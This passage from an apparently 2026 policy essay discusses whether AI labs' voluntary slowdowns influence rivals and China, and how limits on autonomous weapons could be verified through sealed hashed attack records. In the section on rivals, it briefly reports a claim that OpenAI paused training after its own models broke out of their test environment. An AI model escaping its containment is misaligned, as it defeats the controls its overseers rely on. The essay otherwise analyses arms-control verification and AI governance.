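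On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected more fundamentally that perplexity measures only pretraining. A company at the limit could therefore put its effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904, but they rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warns that pushing companies toward reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", and he prefers outside evaluators.

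Kaplan's post also included Anthropic's own curve, published twelve days after OpenAI made its perplexity scores public. This exchange was closer to Osgood's idea than either company's slowdown. So far the companies have matched each other in disclosure rather than in speed. That is a start, because a company has to reveal something about its progress before others can check a limit on it. Getting everyone to agree on a limit will be harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how difficult agreement is.

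### Does slowing down help China?

The usual complaint in Washington is that any American slowdown helps China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks there are two ways to win the AI race, reaching superintelligence first and supplying the open-weight models everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that inspections before release and a duty to withdraw dangerous models would keep American companies from competing, since nobody can recall a model that anyone can download.

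Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America has other ways to restrain China and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and the equipment for making them. His argument is convincing for a six-week delay, because American leads over China usually last months and other American companies can carry on while Anthropic waits.

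But that defence gets weaker if other companies follow Anthropic's example. If all the leading American companies did, the country would slow down too, and its only protection would be China's behaviour and the size of the American lead. Leavy's point about open-weight models also holds, though it concerns rules for releasing models more than the speed of developing them.

Bauschard accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but also worries about America getting too far ahead. If China thought American companies were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, it might act before the advantage became permanent, for instance by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects. The lead that gives America time to slow down may therefore make China think it has little time left to act. An American slowdown might ease that fear, but Chinese officials can see even less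 of Anthropic's delay than American competitors can.

### Has Anthropic slowed down itself?

Critics of Anthropic complain that it called for a slowdown while speeding up. In November METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering, and that each of his proposals would benefit the company. Mowshowitz thinks that when Anthropic tries to lead the field to set an example, it encourages others to race as well as to be careful.

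Amodei accepts part of this, writing that setting an example works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks the example has been worth it.

The work behind the gains METR measured was largely done before the September essay, and the delay came only afterwards, so METR's estimate is not good evidence that Anthropic ignored its own advice. Anthropic's conduct in the eleven weeks between the essays is harder to defend. Amodei had written that he was convinced the pace must slow, and Anthropic could have postponed a training run by a few weeks in September without its competitors' agreement. During those eleven weeks, a sceptical competitor had good reason to doubt that Anthropic would act on the essay.

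### Has any rival slowed down in response?

No rival is known to have slowed down because Anthropic asked it to or set an example. OpenAI is the only plausible candidate. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote in November that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated news digest, dates that pause to 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. But it attributes the pause to OpenAI's own models breaking out of their test environment. Heath reported that OpenAI had also paused frontier training in August, weeks before the essay. If either company followed the other, it was probably Anthropic, though Anthropic's leaders may have drawn the same lesson from the same accidents.

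Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, but none has announced a slowdown of its own. No Chinese company has announced one either, and in November the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro released the strongest open-weight model yet. That model was probably well into development before Amodei wrote his essay, so its release is weak evidence about whether the essay influenced anyone in China.

Competitors have followed Anthropic more readily when they had to give up less to do so. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that after an earlier safety step by Anthropic, the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. He was apparently talking about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which many companies imitated. But a company can write a safety policy without giving up any of its lead, and companies have since added exceptions to several of those policies for cases where competitors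 do not hold back.

It is too early to say that the experiment has failed. Anthropic's first real delay was only days old in early December. If a competitor had quietly slowed its research in response, outsiders would not see the effect until its next models came out late.

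## Can limits on autonomous weapons be checked?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners want a rule that a person must approve every attack, but a drone looks the same whether or not its owner follows that rule. Outsiders may therefore never learn that a state is secretly letting its weapons choose their own targets, whereas a company that secretly keeps training will probably release a better model eventually, and outsiders can then guess what it was doing.

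### The same drone, with and without a person

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a module with a camera and a small computer that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells for about $50 to $100. The module fits most common types of small attack drone. The pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch, and the computer follows the truck and steers the drone into it. The company was also testing software that finds targets by itself, and a drone with both the module and this software would no longer need the pilot's decision.

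Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous might take no more than a software switch. Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones much more easily, by looking for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, counts around 40 countries that already have armed drones and doubts that they will give them up soon. Inspectors couldn't rely on reading the control software either, because armed forces would probably refuse to show it, and a state could install a different version as soon as the inspectors had left.

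The time to respond is also much shorter. In Gan's main example, a leader that pauses AI development has 12 months before its rival catches up. According to Altmann, remote control in combat can involve seconds of signal delay and perhaps minutes of human thought, while an autonomous weapon could react within seconds or fractions of a second. The delay hardly matters against a much weaker enemy, but against an equal one, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can fire them.

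A state cannot detect a violation and respond to it within a single engagement, so the harm depends on how much the state loses before it can respond in later ones. Suppose it loses 3 percent of its remaining vehicles a day in an ordinary war, and 5 percent a day once the enemy's weapons start attacking without human approval. If it needs ten days to notice and let its own weapons do the same, it will have 60 percent of its vehicles left instead of 74 percent. It could probably survive that, but it might not survive a swarm that destroyed most of its air defences in the first hour.

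### What the rules require

The American directive dates from 2012. Its 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the original version relied on an operator "selecting" the target without explaining what that meant. It could mean moving a cursor over the target or only saying "Go". The definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

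The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use more autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It calls for safeguards such as testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It isn't legally binding and doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and neither China nor Russia has joined.

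China has supported a narrow ban in principle. In 2018 its diplomats said they wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a United Nations collection, includes a Chinese paper from 2022 that separates acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if, among other things, it operates without any human control throughout its task and cannot be stopped. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would require China to give up very little.

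The main international talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions.

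The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. Experts will keep drafting the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Altmann finds it striking that verification has played so small a part in this debate. He also notes that opponents of earlier arms control treaties sometimes used verification as a pretext. A better way of checking compliance would therefore remove one objection to a treaty, but might not change Russia's or America's position.

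### What human approval costs in combat

The most widely quoted figures come from the CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones may now take one or two.

These rough figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment, not from a controlled comparison. Several interviewees confirmed the figures, but the study doesn't show that pilots with and without the guidance attacked similar targets in similar conditions. A strike can also count as a success if it lands within a "reasonable" distance of the intended point.

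The size of the gain also depends on the pilots' skill. According to the same study, highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without help. Kirichenko (2025) uses that range as the baseline for all pilots and puts the rate with AI at around 80 percent. Measured from the midpoint of that range, the success rate doubles, whereas the midpoints of the main CSIS ranges give a fivefold increase.

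More importantly, neither comparison measures how much requiring human approval reduces a drone's effectiveness, because the guidance takes over only after a pilot has confirmed the target. The guidance helps mainly because Russian jammers cut the pilot's signal within about 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect, while a drone can lock on from about a kilometre away and fly the rest of the way alone. Ukraine would therefore keep nearly all of this gain under a rule that a person must choose the target, but would lose most of it if a person also had to be able to call off the attack until the moment of impact.

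There is almost no evidence about drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, described a test from two years earlier to New Scientist, which reported it in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Ukrainian forces sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, set to attack anything they found. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and saw that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. The account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) points out that nobody knows how the drones compared with human pilots.

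The test is more informative about detection. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the public learned of the first known killings by fully autonomous drones two years after they happened, and only because someone in the industry talked about them.

Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media. It keeps this rule even though Russia is trying to automate its own drones, as Bondar (2026) describes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukraine's restraint is some evidence that the rule does not put it at too great a disadvantage, but commanders may also have little reason to break the rule yet, since the CSIS study found that the technology was not ready for fully autonomous missions.

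### Sealed records of attacks

Since inspectors can't tell beforehand what a weapon will do, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. Their system would work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible.
2. A computer converts this record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
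3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command. It sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time, but the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors request the records of certain attacks. They check that each record still produces the same hash and that the command came before the shot.

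An enemy that stole the hashes would learn nothing useful from them. Inspectors could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

Random checks could be effective. If 1 percent of a state's recorded attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. But a state that meant to cheat would try to keep those attacks out of the records or make them look legal.

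| How a state might cheat | Would the records reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Altering a record afterwards | Yes, because the hash would no longer match |
| Letting the weapon fire before anyone approves | Yes, if both glass boxes work properly |
| Having operators approve targets without looking | Perhaps, from the video and the time each decision took |
| Having software issue the approval while an operator pretends to | Probably not |
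| Using weapons it never registered | No, though witnesses or wreckage might |
| Keeping an autonomous mode ready but unused | No |

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. Even a genuine command may involve little judgement. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that human control is largely an illusion because operators feel pressure to defer to the machine. The records would at least show how long an operator had spent on a target.

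Small exploding drones are harder to check. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and many destroy themselves along with any device they carry. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before it attacks, but a jammer might block the transmission. Altmann also calls the extra cost negligible, which is more convincing for a large reusable aircraft than for a cheap drone that flies once.

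Nobody has tried the system in a war, and Altmann says that researchers still need to study systematically how a state might cheat. In a separate article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that records, inspections and intelligence together would make cheating too risky for its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Whether they would depends on how large the benefits turn out to be, since a state that expected to win a war quickly might not care what inspectors found a year later.

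A state that holds back alone, without a treaty, could also use sealed records. It could give the hashes to an intermediary that both sides trusted and later release some of the original records to prove that people had ordered the attacks it disclosed.

### Preparing autonomy without using it

Some governments may think they can comply with limits on autonomous weapons without giving up much, by developing weapons with an autonomous mode and leaving it switched off. This is more realistic than keeping an AI laboratory ready to restart, because a state that already has the software could install it within hours or days, while training a new frontier model takes months.

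Unused software can become outdated, however. The CSIS study notes that target recognition needs constant retraining as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. A state at war can collect the necessary data from attacks that people approve, and could compare the software's choices with those people's decisions. A state at peace would have to rely on exercises and footage from other countries' wars, so it would know less about whether its autonomous mode worked.

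Preparation is also little help against a devastating first strike. Gubrud and Altmann would allow automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells where people can't react in time, as long as a person supervises them. This exception would protect a state when waiting for human approval is most dangerous, but would also give the state a legal reason to develop some of the software a forbidden weapon needs.

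Gubrud and Altmann propose banning the development and testing of autonomous weapons as well as their use. They expect that a powerful autonomous weapon would need large tests, which would be hard to hide. That was probably truer in 2013 than it is now, since manufacturers can test target recognition during ordinary attacks in which a person makes the final choice.

The view that self-restraint is only a small disadvantage is therefore mostly right for a state in a long war like Ukraine's, which would have time to switch to autonomous weapons after its first losses. But such a state can't expect much restraint in return, because its rival sees a force that could become autonomous overnight and has good reason to prepare the same option. Both states would then depend on commanders not using that option while losing a battle.

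### When a supplier refuses

A company can also limit how a state uses its AI, as Anthropic tried to do after signing a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which could have included autonomous weapons, since American policy allows some of them.

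On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. In *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) note that neither cited any legal authority. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal that the Pentagon then issued two designations under different laws. The company challenged them in separate courts.

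A federal court in San Francisco ruled in August that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, Press Rundown reports. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

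Neither side could fully check on the other. Anthropic could not monitor how the military used Claude on classified networks, so it asked for a promise. The Pentagon could not be sure that Anthropic, which had strong views about the military's use of AI, would never interfere with a system soldiers relied on.

The Pentagon had also awarded similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within a day of Trump's order. OpenAI says the agreement bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is a weaker limit than the one Anthropic wanted, because the Pentagon can change its own policy. Anthropic's refusal therefore probably did little to restrict what the military could do. It cost the company more than its own contract, because the designation still in force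 also restricts defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.
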